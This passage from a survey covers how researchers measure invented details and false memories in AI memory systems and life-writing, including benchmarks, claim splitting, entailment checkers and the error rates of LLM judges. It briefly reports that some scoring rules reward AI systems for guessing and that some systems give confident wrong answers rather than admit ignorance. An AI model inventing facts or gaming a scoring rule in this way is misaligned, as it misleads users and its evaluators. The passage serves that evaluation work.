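*HaluMem* used GPT-4o to refine the synthetic users' profiles, write the answers and judge the results, so anything the model tends to miss could affect all three steps. Several of the benchmark's authors also helped build MemOS, the system that did best on most measures. The systems tested date from 2025.

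### Later systems

Newer systems remember far more, but not all of them resist distractors better.

| System | Recall | False-memory resistance | False answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MemOS (2025) | 74.1% | 44.9% | 15.2% |
| MemReader (April 2026) | 96.6% | 19.2% | 28.7% |
| MOSAIC (July 2026) | 83.9% | 69.7% | 10.2% |

*MemReader* (2026) describes a small model trained to select what to store. It captured nearly every genuine memory but also accepted four out of five distractors. It may have accepted them because the larger model that produced its training examples was instructed, "Do not distinguish between the user or the assistant".

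An even smaller version of MemReader uses a stricter prompt, which keeps the assistant's statements only if the user "acknowledged or responded to" them. It resisted 33.8% of distractors, still fewer than MemOS did. This rule could also let "your sister" into memory, because the phone's owner did respond to the message. *MemReader*'s results table marks lower resistance as better, contrary to HaluMem's definition.

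MOSAIC, the system in *Accurate and Efficient Long-Term Memory for LLM Agents* (2026), beat MemOS on both recall and resistance, so a system can improve on one without getting worse on the other. But on the longer conversations, its resistance was only 35.6%. The MOSAIC and MemReader papers both copied the older systems' scores from HaluMem instead of rerunning those systems with newer models, and MemReader's developers used GPT-4.1-mini instead of GPT-4o to answer and judge. Some of the differences may therefore not be due to memory design.

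*Route to Remember* (2026) notes that HaluMem uses each question only in the session where it first becomes answerable. HaluMem therefore doesn't show how long a false memory lasts, and the MirageBench pilot was too small to determine this.

### Looking inside the store

Most benchmarks check only a memory system's answers, but HaluMem also checks the stored items. Toma, de Kernier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Downstream QA*, tested how much checking the stored items matters. Their benchmark, FEB-30, has 30 sequences of business documents in which a fact changes or stays the same. After each document, they compared the facts in a memory system's store with the facts it should have held, and at the end they asked questions in the usual way.

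The stored facts scored 60.6% on average and the answers 48.8%. In about a fifth of the sequences, the system passed on one measure and failed on the other. A false answer is therefore only weak evidence of a false memory, and a correct answer doesn't prove that the memory is sound.

The inspection also revealed errors that questions would have missed. The system had to classify each new piece of information, for example as a new fact, an update or a confirmation, and was right only 20% of the time. When a document only confirmed a stored fact, the system still changed the fact 22% of the time. Toma and colleagues studied one basic design on technical and business topics, so these rates may not apply to personal facts.

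### Questions about things the user never said

Another way to test for invention is to ask about something the user never mentioned. If the phone's owner has never talked about a birthday present from Marta, the system should answer "What did Marta give me for my birthday?" by saying it doesn't know. Two widely used benchmarks from 2024, LongMemEval and LoCoMo, include questions like this.

In LongMemEval, 30 of the 500 questions have no answer in the chat history, and the system should decline to answer them. Recent systems nearly always do. *MemStrata* (2026) reports 28 correct refusals out of 30 for its own system, and 28 and 29 for two versions of a rival, Letta. *MutMem* (2026) also reports 28.

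Thirty questions are too few to tell such systems apart. A score of 28 is compatible with a true rate from about 79% to 98%. The overall LongMemEval score is even less informative about invention, because a system could invent an answer to all 30 and still score 94%. The best result that *Auditing Long-Term Memory Evaluation* (2026) could confirm from raw counts was 478 out of 500, or 95.6%. The benchmark's successor, *LongMemEval-V2* (2026), tests memory of a work environment, not of a user's life.

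Reported scores vary widely on LoCoMo's 446 "adversarial" questions, many of which have false premises. *Synthius-Mem* (2026) reports 2 errors on 442 of them, and *Scalaris* (2026) reports 98.7% correct. MutMem scored 68.8% when a language model judged its answers and 84.3 when a fixed formula scored the same answers. The scoring is unreliable partly because 444 of the questions have no reference answer, as *ATANT v1.1* (2026) points out.

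The original rule gives a point whenever a model responds that no information is available. *The Sleeping Agent* (2026) leaves questions scored this way out of its main results because the rule rewards a system that has lost the conversation. False-memory resistance has the same weakness, and the remedy in both cases is to look at the answerable questions too. Scalaris got 90.8% of those right, so an empty memory can't explain its high score.

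Many evaluations skip the adversarial questions. According to *MemForest* (2026), the public test code for Mem0 and another system, EverMemOS, leaves them out. *HEAMS* (2026) doesn't score them either, and its judge marks "I don't know" as wrong on the remaining questions. That scoring rule creates the same incentive to guess that Kalai and colleagues found in most general benchmarks.

Results from real conversations are less impressive. In *RealCompanion* (2026), one memory system declined to answer an average of 80% of the unanswerable questions across ten people. Supermemory, tested on two people, declined 100% of these questions for one and 63% for the other. A system's performance on a few users may therefore be a poor predictor of its performance on others.

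Remembering more doesn't necessarily make a system better at admitting ignorance. In *Ground Truth First* (2026), 93.9% of the most accurate system's errors were specific wrong answers rather than admissions of ignorance, compared with 62.7% for the least accurate system. Users of the most accurate system therefore rarely got a warning when it failed, although it made up the fewest answers overall.

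These tests might not reveal where the detail about the sister came from. If the memory store already includes a sister, a question about the user's sister looks answerable, and the system will name Marta.

### Memory failures that are not inventions

Two other benchmarks measure harm from memory, though mostly not harm from invented details. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models overuse what they know about a user. With memory, models brought up hobbies in answers to unrelated questions, repeated themselves and agreed with the user too readily. Their scores were 26% to 61% lower than those of the same models without memory. These problems can occur even when the remembered details are true.

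The exception is a set of 200 questions that refer to false versions of real memories and test whether the model accepts them. Without memory, GPT-4o-mini scored 68 out of 100 for resisting the false versions. With any of four memory methods, it scored between 22 and 27. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 26 without memory and between 14 and 17 with it. The real memory may be similar enough to the false version that the model treats it as confirmation. These are old models, but the result suggests that true memories can make a model more likely to accept a false one.

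PFQABench, the benchmark in Sun, Zhan and colleagues' *When Personalization Misleads* (2026), tests whether a user's history distorts a model's answers to factual questions. It attributes an error to personalization if the model answers correctly without the history and wrongly with it. In a simulation, small models playing learners had 10.5% lower factual accuracy, on average, after lessons from a personalized model than after lessons from an ordinary one.

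The proposed remedy uses a classifier that estimates, from the model's internal activations, whether the user's history is interfering with a factual answer. If so, the method weakens or removes the history's effect. This raised the combined score for factual and personal questions by more than 50% on average. But it wouldn't remove an invented sister from the history, because it is designed to keep answers about the world accurate and assumes the user's history is true.

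### Labels for stated and inferred facts

A more direct remedy is to store each detail with its source. The entry "Marta is moving to Porto" would be labeled "stated by the user, 10 June", and "Marta is the user's sister" would be labeled "said by the assistant, not confirmed". A model writing a toast could then leave out the unconfirmed detail or ask the user about it.

Many memory systems discard the source of a fact. *Agent Zero Memory* (2026) compares several designs and reports that Mem0 loses the source when it updates an entry, and that Memobase deletes its sources. Supermemory keeps the passage that a memory came from. Agent Zero Memory stores facts tied to a source separately from inferences that it may later revise.

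MOSAIC applies a similar idea before it stores anything. It gives each new detail a confidence score between 0 and 1, based on whether the user stated it or the system inferred it, whether it agrees with earlier entries, and how specific it is. If the score is below 0.6, the system holds the detail back and asks the user about it at the next suitable moment. This may be one reason MOSAIC resisted more distractors than MemOS, but the two systems differ in many ways, and the published results don't include a version of MOSAIC without the check.

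The best evidence that labels help comes from *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Its system, MEMIR, keeps the original wording of a conversation, search cues and claims separate. Only claims linked to a verbatim passage can serve as facts, and the answering model is instructed to reply "insufficient evidence" when those claims don't cover the question. On the unanswerable questions in the BEAM-100K benchmark, MEMIR scored 37.5%, compared with 25% for the best of five other systems.

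The improvement is small in absolute terms. BEAM-100K has 400 questions in ten categories, so if the categories are equal in size, MEMIR handled 15 of 40 unanswerable questions correctly and the next-best system handled 10. The instruction to admit insufficient evidence may account for some of the difference. Jin and colleagues could have checked the result on a much larger set, LoCoMo's adversarial questions, but they left those questions out of their other test.

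A link to a verbatim passage wouldn't be enough in Marta's case, because the chatbot did write "your sister". The label would also have to record who wrote the passage.

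## Splitting an account into claims and checking them against records

A diary entry can be partly true, for example when it describes a real ferry trip but mentions an invented sister. Evaluators therefore usually split an account into separate claims, check each one against the person's records, and report how many the records support.

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, turned this into a standard measure. They had three AI systems write biographies of 183 people, split each biography into "atomic facts" (short statements with one piece of information each), and had annotators check them against Wikipedia. The score of one text is

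FActScore = facts that the source supports / all facts in the text

A model's FActScore is the average share of supported facts across its texts, excluding refusals. The method checks individual facts rather than whole sentences because ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 facts on average, and 40% of them mixed supported and unsupported facts. ChatGPT's score of 58% is long out of date, but many later checkers use the same design. *OpenFActScore* (2025) is an open-source version.

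The score rests on the assumptions that nobody can reasonably dispute whether the source supports a fact, that every fact matters equally, and that the pieces of information in the source don't conflict or overlap. Min and colleagues chose biographies and Wikipedia because they come fairly close to meeting these conditions. A diary checked against the photos and calendar on a phone doesn't, because people can disagree about whether a photo of two smiling friends supports "we were happy", an invented death matters more than a wrong weekday, and the calendar may conflict with a photo.

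### The procedure

For a first-person account, the procedure has six steps:

1. Assemble the record, with a date for each item, and note which items the model received before it wrote.
2. Split the text into claims.
3. Resolve expressions such as "I", "my brother" and "that summer", so that each claim makes sense by itself.
4. Search the record for passages that bear on each claim.
5. Give each claim a verdict, and keep the passage that justifies it.
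6. Count the verdicts and compute the rates.

The diary entry about Marta contains nine claims. The earlier table listed seven because it combined the ferry and the day into one claim and included the father's death in the claim about the funeral.

| Claim | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The narrator and Marta took the ferry together | Photo | Supported |
| This was on Saturday 14 June | Date of the photo | Supported |
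| They had lunch together that day | Calendar entry, with the photo | Supported |
| Marta is moving to Porto | Message of 10 June | Supported |
| Marta is the narrator's sister | None | Absent |
| The narrator cried the whole way home | None | Absent |
| The narrator's father is dead | None | Absent |
| The two had not spoken since his funeral | None | Absent |
| The narrator learned of the move over this lunch | Message of 10 June | Contradicted |

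The record supports 4 of 9 claims (44%), does not cover another 4 (44%) and contradicts 1 (11%). FActScore would report only the 44% supported, without separating claims the record contradicts from those it does not cover. The model received all three items, so a check against the supplied evidence alone would give the same verdicts.

The rate also depends on how finely the evaluator splits the text. If we also count as separate claims that Marta exists, that the narrator knows her and that the narrator was on a ferry, the record supports 7 of 12 claims, or 58%, though the diary entry hasn't changed. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, point out that splitting has no clear endpoint. Their example is a sentence about a plastic bag ban in California and New York, which could be split all the way down to "California exists".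 Rates are therefore comparable only between texts split by the same extractor.

### Extracting the claims

An extractor can miss a claim, such as a mention of a sister, and then nobody checks it. It can also write a claim that the account never asserted, and evaluators then count the extractor's error against the account.

Metropolitansky and Larson of Microsoft Research compared their extractor, Claimify, with three others on answers by Microsoft's Copilot chatbot. All four ran on GPT-4o. In the table, a claim is faithful if it must be true whenever the original text is true. Coverage is the share of the text's checkable details that the claims included.

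| Extractor | Claims examined | Faithful claims | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 12,406 | 99.0% | 87.6% |
| VeriScore | 7,420 | 99.2% | 56.1% |
| SAFE | 22,786 | 96.6% | 87.4% |
| DnD | 27,717 | 89.1% | 92.2% |

VeriScore almost never distorted the text but left out nearly half of the details. DnD left out the fewest details, but about one in nine of its claims did not follow from the text.

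Stronger models miss fewer claims. *Peerify* (2026), a benchmark for checking claims in reviews of scientific papers, reports F1 scores of 0.895 for o4-mini and 0.915 for GPT-5-mini, compared with 0.707 for the small model Qwen3-4B. F1 combines the share of extracted claims that are right with the share of real claims that the extractor found. Most of the difference came from claims that the small model missed. In medicine, *FactEHR* compared how several models split 2,168 clinical notes into facts and also found large differences. Llama 3 extracted fewer facts than Gemini and was less consistent.

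When a sentence lists several subjects and several findings, splitting it into claims can pair a subject with the wrong finding. In an example from Chung and colleagues, a summary listed four tests, including a heart ultrasound, and then three conditions that the tests had ruled out. The extractor produced the claim that the heart ultrasound showed no infection around the eyes, which a heart ultrasound cannot show.

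Two of Claimify's rules suit factual answers but not diaries. It removes content that nobody could verify, so it would probably drop a sentence like "I had never felt so alone" before the check. It also drops any sentence whose meaning it can't determine from the context. A model that writes "he never forgave me for that summer" would then have fewer claims that could fail the check than a model that names the man and the year. Anyone using such a tool on a memoir should at least report how many sentences it dropped.

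### Resolving "I", "my brother" and "that summer"

"I" normally refers to the person whose account it is, except inside quoted speech. "My brother" is harder to identify if the person has two brothers, and an evaluator can usually work out the year of "that summer" from something earlier in the account.

The evaluator should interpret each claim using the account alone and use the record only to check it. Suppose the record describes Marta as a friend. A model that uses the record to interpret "my sister Marta" might rewrite it as "Marta, a friend of the narrator", and the check would miss the invented family tie. To avoid such corrections, HallDetect, the system described in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar, 2026), copies claims word for word. But copied claims keep their pronouns, and the system's main weakness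 was pronouns separated from the names they refer to, which led it to find contradictions where there were none.

A claim can also lose context it needs. If the extractor shortens the sentence about the journey home to "The narrator cried", a message from March about a sad film would support it. Metropolitansky and Larson test for this by writing a second version of each claim with as much context as possible, then searching for evidence for both versions. A claim fails if the two versions get different verdicts, or if the evidence for the short version does not support the full one. Even with Claimify, about one claim in five failed.

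Claimify uses brackets to mark context it has inferred and added, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]". A diary claim could have the same form, such as "The narrator and Marta had not spoken since Dad's funeral [date unknown]". The brackets show readers which words came from the account and which came from the extractor.

### Comparing a claim with the evidence

Many checkers treat the verdict as a question of entailment. A passage entails a claim if the claim must be true given the passage, contradicts it if the claim can't be true, and is neutral otherwise. HallDetect cuts the source into pieces of five different sizes, from the whole document down to a sixteenth of it, and has a small model estimate these probabilities for every piece. The score of a claim is

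score = highest probability of entailment − highest probability of contradiction

Every piece of the phone's record is neutral on "Marta is my sister", so both terms are low and the score is near zero, meaning the claim is absent from the record. The second term should be high for the claim that the narrator learned of the move over lunch, but only if the model's input includes both the message and its date, because the message doesn't contradict the claim without the date.

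HallDetect flags a whole text if the evidence against even one claim is at least as strong as the evidence for it. On news summaries, it caught 96% to 100% of the unfaithful ones, but only 58% to 64% of the texts it flagged were unfaithful. When the same entailment model compared the whole summary with the whole article, it caught only 52% of the unfaithful summaries, but 83% of its flags were right. On summaries of dialogue, at most about 22% of HallDetect's flags were right. This suggests that it may work poorly when the records are chat messages, although Oukelmoun and colleagues deliberately used small, compressed models from 2024.

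The best current systems do better but still make many mistakes. Hobbs and Hinson's *GauntletScore* (2026) reports results on LLM-AggreFact, a collection of 29,320 claims from eleven datasets, each with a source text and a human verdict. Their system, which they sell, combines three models and counts a contradiction only if two of them agree. On average, it accepted 81.9% of supported claims and caught 77.2% of unsupported ones. The mean of the two, 79.5%, matched the best score on the public leaderboard in November 2026.

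Suppose a memoir has 100 claims, of which 60 are supported and 40 are not. At these rates, the checker would catch 31 of the 40 unsupported claims, miss the other 9 and wrongly flag 11 supported ones. It would report 42 unsupported claims, close to the true 40, because the two kinds of error nearly cancel out. Min and colleagues also found that the automatic checker that judged single facts better did not always produce the more accurate overall score. A checker can therefore be good enough to compare two models but too unreliable to show a person which of their memories are false.

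Some apparent errors come from flaws in the benchmark. *FaithLens* (2025) uses a cleaned version of LLM-AggreFact and another dataset because an earlier analysis found that 9.1% of the original examples were ambiguous and 6.6% had the wrong label.

Splitting helps most when a long and mostly accurate text contains one wrong detail, as a memoir often does. On full-length news articles with summaries of several sentences, Hobbs and Hinson's system caught 33 of 57 unsupported summaries, while one of its three models caught 21 when it judged each summary as a whole. Of the 15 summaries that only the full system judged correctly, it got 8 right because it read one sentence at a time.

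A verdict should also quote the passage it refers to, because a model can detect that a text contains an error without being able to identify it. Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, planted errors, including invented details, in passages about real people and things. The best of 14 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged about 84% of the passages correctly, and most of the others managed 50% to 70%. Nearly all of them did much worse when they had to point to the error and correct it. The models had no records to check and relied on what they had learned in training, which would be little help in verifying what a private person did on a Saturday.

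### When true claims make a false scene

Consider a shorter diary entry:

> Marta and I took the ferry on Saturday. Over lunch I learned that she was moving to Porto.

The record supports four of the account's five claims, so the account scores 80%. The false claim is the last one, that the narrator learned during the lunch that Marta was moving to Porto. If the extractor shortens it to "The narrator learned that Marta was moving to Porto", the record supports that too, and the score rises to 100% even though the scene never happened as described.

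In *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) built MontageLie, a benchmark of texts that present events from a source in a false order. They took 1,303 summaries of television episodes and books and had GPT-4o-mini list the events of each in order. They then shuffled each list and had the model write a new text that presented the shuffled order as the real one. In their example, Mike is violent towards Amy, she leaves him, and she later goes out with John. When the outing with John comes first, it seems to have provoked the violence.

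FActScore did no better than chance at telling the false texts from the accurate summaries (AUROC 0.50). The best existing method, in which GPT-4o-mini read the whole text at once, reached 0.64. Zheng and colleagues mostly tested small models, and today's best models would probably do much better at reading the whole text. But a better model would not fix FActScore, because FActScore never compares one fact with another.

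Their alternative, DoveScore, separates events from lasting descriptions and checks the order of the events:

DoveScore = α × (share of events supported) × (order score) + (1 − α) × (share of descriptions supported)

Here α is the proportion of facts that are events, and the order score is 1 minus the share of event pairs in the wrong order. The short diary entry has three events (the ferry, the lunch and learning of the move) and one description (Marta is moving to Porto), so α is 0.75. Each of the four facts is true on its own, but the narrator learned of the move before the other two events. Assuming the ferry came before lunch, two of the three event pairs are in the wrong order. The order score is 1/3, and DoveScore is 0.75 × 1 × 1/3 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.5.

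On MontageLie, DoveScore reached an AUROC of 0.65, far better than FActScore but barely better than judging the whole text at once. It also checks only the order of events, so it could miss a real conversation that a model moved from a ferry to a restaurant without changing the sequence.

A stricter method is to score scenes, which are groups of claims that the account joins into one episode. The evaluator checks each scene against the record. A scene is contradicted if the record contradicts any part of it, including a link between claims. It is supported if the record supports all of it, and absent otherwise. The short entry contains one scene, which is contradicted, so it scores 0 out of 1.

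Scene scoring has the opposite fault, since it treats a scene with one wrong detail like one that is wrong throughout. It also penalizes longer scenes. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of being supported, a scene with ten claims passes only about 60% of the time (0.95^10). An evaluator should report both scores. A high claim score with a low scene score suggests grounded drift.

No method of splitting removes the problem. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, found no criterion in the work it reviewed that guarantees splitting a claim preserves its truth. A split that preserves truth may still lose what the sentence implied. In the original entry, the only false part of "she told me she was moving to Porto" may be the implication that this was news, and a list of literal claims would leave that implication out.

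### Hard cases

"We had not spoken since Dad's funeral" asserts a long silence and presupposes that the father is dead. Negating a sentence can reveal its presuppositions, because they survive the negation. "We had spoken since Dad's funeral" still presupposes a funeral. An extractor that lists only assertions will miss the father's death, the most serious invention in the entry.

Presuppositions also make claims depend on each other. If the father is alive, there was no funeral, so the silence can't be dated from it. Min and colleagues found this in biographies, where some claims made sense only if an earlier, false claim was true. They labelled these "irrelevant" but still counted them in the total, so one invented detail could lower the score several times. It seems clearer to count the father's death once and list the claims that depend on it.

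The assumption that nobody can dispute the verdict fails for feelings. Another passenger could have seen the person crying, and a message sent that evening ("cried all the way back") would be good evidence of it. But nobody else could have observed whether the person felt abandoned. An evaluator can check whether they expressed the feeling at the time, and should report feelings separately so that they don't get overlooked among the dates and places.

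Evaluators need to decide in advance how to treat harmless inferences, such as that the planned lunch took place. They can use Claimify's standard for resolving ambiguity, which is whether a group of readers would probably agree. Most readers would accept that the lunch took place, but few would infer that Marta is a sister because the two took a ferry together. An evaluator who wants to distinguish accepted inferences from claims found directly in the records can give them a separate label, "supported by inference".

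Some claims are true only for a time. The labelling rules of *AVeriTeC* (2023), a dataset of real-world claims, include the example "Alice is a strong supporter of industrial subsidies". If Alice supports them now but used to oppose them, the evidence may count as conflicting. If the claim is that she has always supported them, any past period of opposition refutes it. In a diary, "now" means the date of the entry. The claim that the two have not spoken since the funeral covers the whole period, so one phone call during it would refute the claim, but no single record could confirm it. The calendar entry suggests that they had arranged to meet, but they may have done so in writing, without speaking.

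Checking facts one at a time can also miss errors when two people share a name. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, describe a biography of Dick Hanley that combines the birth year of a swimmer with the death date of a football coach. Wikipedia supports every fact, so the FActScore is 100%, even though the man described never existed. They propose grouping the facts that a reader would take to be about one person, finding the Wikipedia page that best fits the group, and checking the whole group against that page alone. When human annotators applied this rule, scores fell 8% to 16% below FActScore.

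The Marta example also depends on this. If the message of 10 June was about a colleague also called Marta, it doesn't support the move to Porto or contradict the lunch scene. Both claims then count as absent, and the supported share falls from 4 of 9 claims to 3 of 9.

### What makes a record usable

A record can support a claim only if it is independent of the account. If an assistant drafted the diary entry and then saved "Marta is the user's sister" in its memory, that memory is not evidence for the claim. Neither is the word of a friend who knows the story only from reading it. Hobbs and Hinson's system counts evidence with a shared origin only once, which is a good rule for human witnesses too.

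How much a claim's absence from the records counts against it depends on how complete they are. If a complete family tree has no Marta, she probably isn't a sister, but we learn almost nothing if three items from a phone don't mention a sister. In a sample of 30 errors by one AI system, Min and colleagues found 7 claims that Wikipedia should have contained if they were true. One was a role for the actress Julia Faye in *Cleopatra* (1934), which neither her page nor the film's mentions. The same reasoning doesn't work for a claim about crying on a ferry, because records would rarely mention it even if it were true.

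Dates matter because many false scenes place true facts at the wrong time. The evaluator needs to know both when something happened and when somebody recorded it. A photo file may carry the date someone copied it, and a letter may describe events from years before.

Some sources are also more reliable than others. Min and colleagues found a Wikipedia page where a table correctly listed one award for a film, but a sentence credited it with several. An evaluator who ranks the sources before reading the account can't pick whichever one gives the more convenient verdict.

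### VeriFact

VeriFact, Chung and colleagues' system for hospital summaries, checks each summary against the patient's private records. The language model Llama 3.1 70B splits both the summary and the patient's notes into short statements. For each statement in the summary, the system retrieves up to 50 statements from the notes, each labeled with its note type, author type and time. The model then gives a verdict and a reason.

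For summaries written by AI, clinicians agreed with each other on 88.5% of claims, and VeriFact agreed with the clinicians' final labels on 88.8%. For whole sentences, the figures were 84.7% and 92.7%. Chung and colleagues conclude that VeriFact checks facts better than the average clinician, but the comparison favours the software. The final labels came from majority votes and discussion, which remove individual slips, so a single clinician would probably also agree with those labels more often than with a colleague.

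The high figures mostly reflect claims that the notes plainly support. Agreement between clinicians was only 34% on claims in AI-written summaries that at least one clinician had marked Not Supported. VeriFact was also weak at distinguishing claims the notes contradict from claims they don't mention. On summaries written by doctors, merging these two verdicts raised its agreement by 10 to 15 percentage points, but only to about 79%. VeriFact is therefore better evidence that software can confirm supported claims than that it can distinguish an invented detail, such as a sister who doesn't exist, from a true one missing from the records.

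The amount of evidence mattered more than any other setting. Agreement rose as the system retrieved more statements and was still rising at 50. Searching the patient's entire record also worked better than searching only the current hospital stay. An "absent" label therefore depends partly on how much evidence the system retrieved.

VeriFact treats everything in the notes as true. Hospital records contain wrong diagnoses and outdated text copied from earlier notes, and an error can remain in the record after a doctor has corrected it in a later note. A phone's records have similar problems, such as a calendar entry for a lunch that someone cancelled by voice. Llama 3.1 is also an old model, but researchers can test newer ones on the same labelled statements, which the repository PhysioNet distributes as *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* (2026).

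### The person's own ruling

The most obvious person to check an account is its subject. In *MonperrusBench*, Monperrus (2026) asked 29 language models for a "biography of Martin Monperrus" and marked the errors himself. The biographies were in the third person and drew on whatever the models had learned in training, but the method would also work for a diary or memoir. Its main advantage is that the subject can identify invented details that records cannot disprove. No archive could establish that Monperrus does not take photographs for pleasure, but he could immediately tell that photography was an invented hobby.

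Thirteen models made no errors. Others got Monperrus's birth year wrong, named the wrong universities, or listed prizes that Monperrus had never won. The error counts are hard to compare because the longest answer, which had at least ten errors, was eight times as long as the shortest, which had none. The number of errors per claim would have been a fairer measure.

Monperrus also tested whether models could find the errors when given a list of all the false statements he had already identified. The best model reached an F1 of 0.93. A judge used this way only matches text against the list, so it can't discover invented details that aren't on the list.

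Monperrus calls this ground truth "perfect", which is too strong. He surely knows where he studied, but counting errors is a separate task, and the paper reports eight errors for GPT-4 in one place and seven in another. Memory is less reliable for the small details of ordinary days, which even healthy people confabulate to some degree. The person may also have reasons to prefer one version of events, especially in a memoir.

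Evaluators do best to treat a ruling as one more dated source. It is strong evidence about whether Marta is a sister and whether the father is alive, but much weaker evidence about who said what over lunch. If the phone's owner now says that the news about Porto came at lunch, the message of 10 June is still better evidence. The order of questions matters too. If an evaluator asks "What do you remember about the journey home?" before showing the diary entry, the entry can't influence the answer. If the evaluator shows the entry first and then asks "Did you cry?", the owner may repeat the model's story.

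## How reliable the judges are

A person can check the nine claims in a diary entry, but not the 143,616 claims in MirageBench. Evaluators use an LLM judge at that scale, so the rate of invented details they publish depends on the judge's mistakes as well as the writing model's.

### Testing a judge

The most direct way to test a judge is to have people label a random sample of claims without seeing its verdicts, as Sun and colleagues did with 400 claims. People who first read a confident verdict and the reason for it may just agree. At least two people should label the same claims. If they agree on only 85% of them, a judge that matches one of them 85% of the time does about as well as a person could.

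A second judge from another model family is cheaper and can relabel everything. In *Ground Truth First*, Quentin Spencer had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 grade answers about made-up users, then had DeepSeek V3.2 regrade 8,985 of them. The two judges agreed on 87.9% of the answers, with a kappa of 0.60. Of the answers they disagreed on, Claude accepted 1,029 and DeepSeek accepted 54.

One of Spencer's comparisons reversed when the judge changed. With nine weeks of history, the best memory system beat a model that reread the whole history by 93.2% to 88.9% according to Claude, but lost by 80.2% to 84.0% according to DeepSeek. The result is therefore fragile. Only people could settle which judge was right, and Spencer had not yet had them do so.

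Two judges can also make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if their errors were independent. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, had judges vote on which of two answers was better. One small model was right 46.3% of the time with a single vote and only 48.2% with a majority of five, because it made nearly the same errors each time. Juries of models from different families also did worse than they would have with independent errors.

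Evaluators can also test a judge by planting false details. They might take 50 diary entries that the records fully support, add an invented relative to half of them, and count how many the judge flags. This way, nobody has to decide afterwards which details are false. But planted details may be easier or harder to catch than the ones models invent on their own.

### From flagged claims to invented ones

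Two numbers describe a judge's mistakes. Sensitivity is the share of invented details that it flags, and specificity is the share of sound claims that it passes. Together with the true rate of invention, they determine the share of all claims that the judge flags:

flagged = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

The first term is the invented details that the judge catches, and the second is the sound claims that it flags by mistake. Solving for the true rate gives

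true rate = (flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces this correction to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen. Lee, Zeng and colleagues recommend it for LLM judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025).

Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9 flags 12% of claims as invented. The true rate of invented claims is then (0.12 + 0.9 − 1) / (0.8 + 0.9 − 1), or about 3%. Out of 1,000 claims, about 29 are invented, and the judge catches about 23 of them. It also flags about 97 of the 971 sound claims, so about four out of five flags are false alarms.

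The judge is still right about 90% of the claims, but overall accuracy means little when few claims are invented. A judge that passed every claim would be right about 97% of them and catch no inventions.

When inventions are very common, the judge undercounts them instead. If 97% of the claims are invented, the same judge flags only 78% of all claims. Its missed inventions and false flags cancel out only when a third of the claims are invented.

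The corrected rate of 3% is also uncertain, because evaluators estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity from claims that people have labelled. If people label 100 invented claims and 100 sound ones, Lee and colleagues' variance formula gives a margin of about 8 percentage points around the 3%, however many claims the judge labels. Cutting the margin to 2 points would take about 1,700 labelled sound claims, and labelling more invented claims would hardly help. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a small pilot sample of both kinds first, then using the results to decide which kind needs more labels.

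The share of claims a judge flags is hard to interpret without knowing how often the judge misses invented claims and how often it flags true ones. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) tested judges on feedback about 366 faulty programs written by high-school students. The judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. If a judge with a specificity of 0.96 and a sensitivity of 0.25 flagged 12% of the claims in a memoir, the share of invented claims would be about 38%.

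The correction becomes unstable when the judge's sensitivity and specificity add up to only slightly more than 1, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out. If the judge flags claims at random, they add up to exactly 1 and the formula divides by zero.

The formula also assumes that the judge is as reliable on everything else as it is on the labelled sample. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), people labelled 164 pairs of items from reviews of scientific papers as similar or not. GPT-5.4 had a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968 on these pairs, and the researchers used both numbers to correct its results on 65,704 pairs. This may be reasonable when all the pairs are of the same kind, but a judge may detect an invented prize in a letter of recommendation and miss an invented feeling in a diary, so each genre needs its own labelled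 sample. None of the judges Yang and colleagues tested did best on all four datasets.

No correction helps if the judge flags nothing, because the formula then gives zero or a negative number. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes a chatbot that takes orders for a coffee brand. The chatbot's automatic quality check did not mark any of 100 test conversations as failed, but human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects in them.

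In a set of 220 conversations, the judge behind the quality check wrote 125 notes about suspected bugs, 114 of which described mishandled order confirmations or shopping carts. It scored 113 of those under "brand voice" because the only other categories were intent and personalization. The quality check never used these scores. A judge of diaries could fail in a similar way if its instructions have no category for a false scene made of true claims.

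### Agreement on lopsided verdicts

Suppose two raters check the same 60 scenes, and each passes only one, but not the same one. They agree on the other 58, or 96.7%. Since each fails 59 of the 60, they would be expected to agree on (59/60)² + (1/60)², or 96.72%, by chance alone. Kappa is (0.9667 − 0.9672) / (1 − 0.9672), or about −0.02. If both had passed the same scene, kappa would be 1.

Both figures are correct, but neither is much use alone. The raters clearly agree that nearly every scene fails, but two passes are too few to show whether they can recognize a sound one. Renze left out kappa for this reason when nearly all of the memoir's scenes failed. Reporting the counts is clearer. Both raters failed 58 scenes, and each passed one scene that the other failed. A sample with plenty of both sound and failing scenes would be better still.

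### Errors in the answer key

These methods assume correct reference labels, but the memory benchmark LoCoMo contains some errors. In *We audited LoCoMo*, penfieldlabs (2026) found errors that distort the scores in 99 of 1,540 questions (6.4%), so a perfect system could score only about 93.6%.

In one conversation, a speaker mentions "this beauty", and the accompanying image's caption describes a red sports car. The expected answer is "Ferrari 488 GTB", which appears only in the text an annotator used to search for a stock photo. Memory systems never receive that text. A system could lose the point for answering "a red sports car" but would gain it if it happened to invent the right model.

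Another 24 questions attribute a statement to the wrong speaker. Treating a chatbot's "your sister" as a fact about the user is the same kind of mistake.

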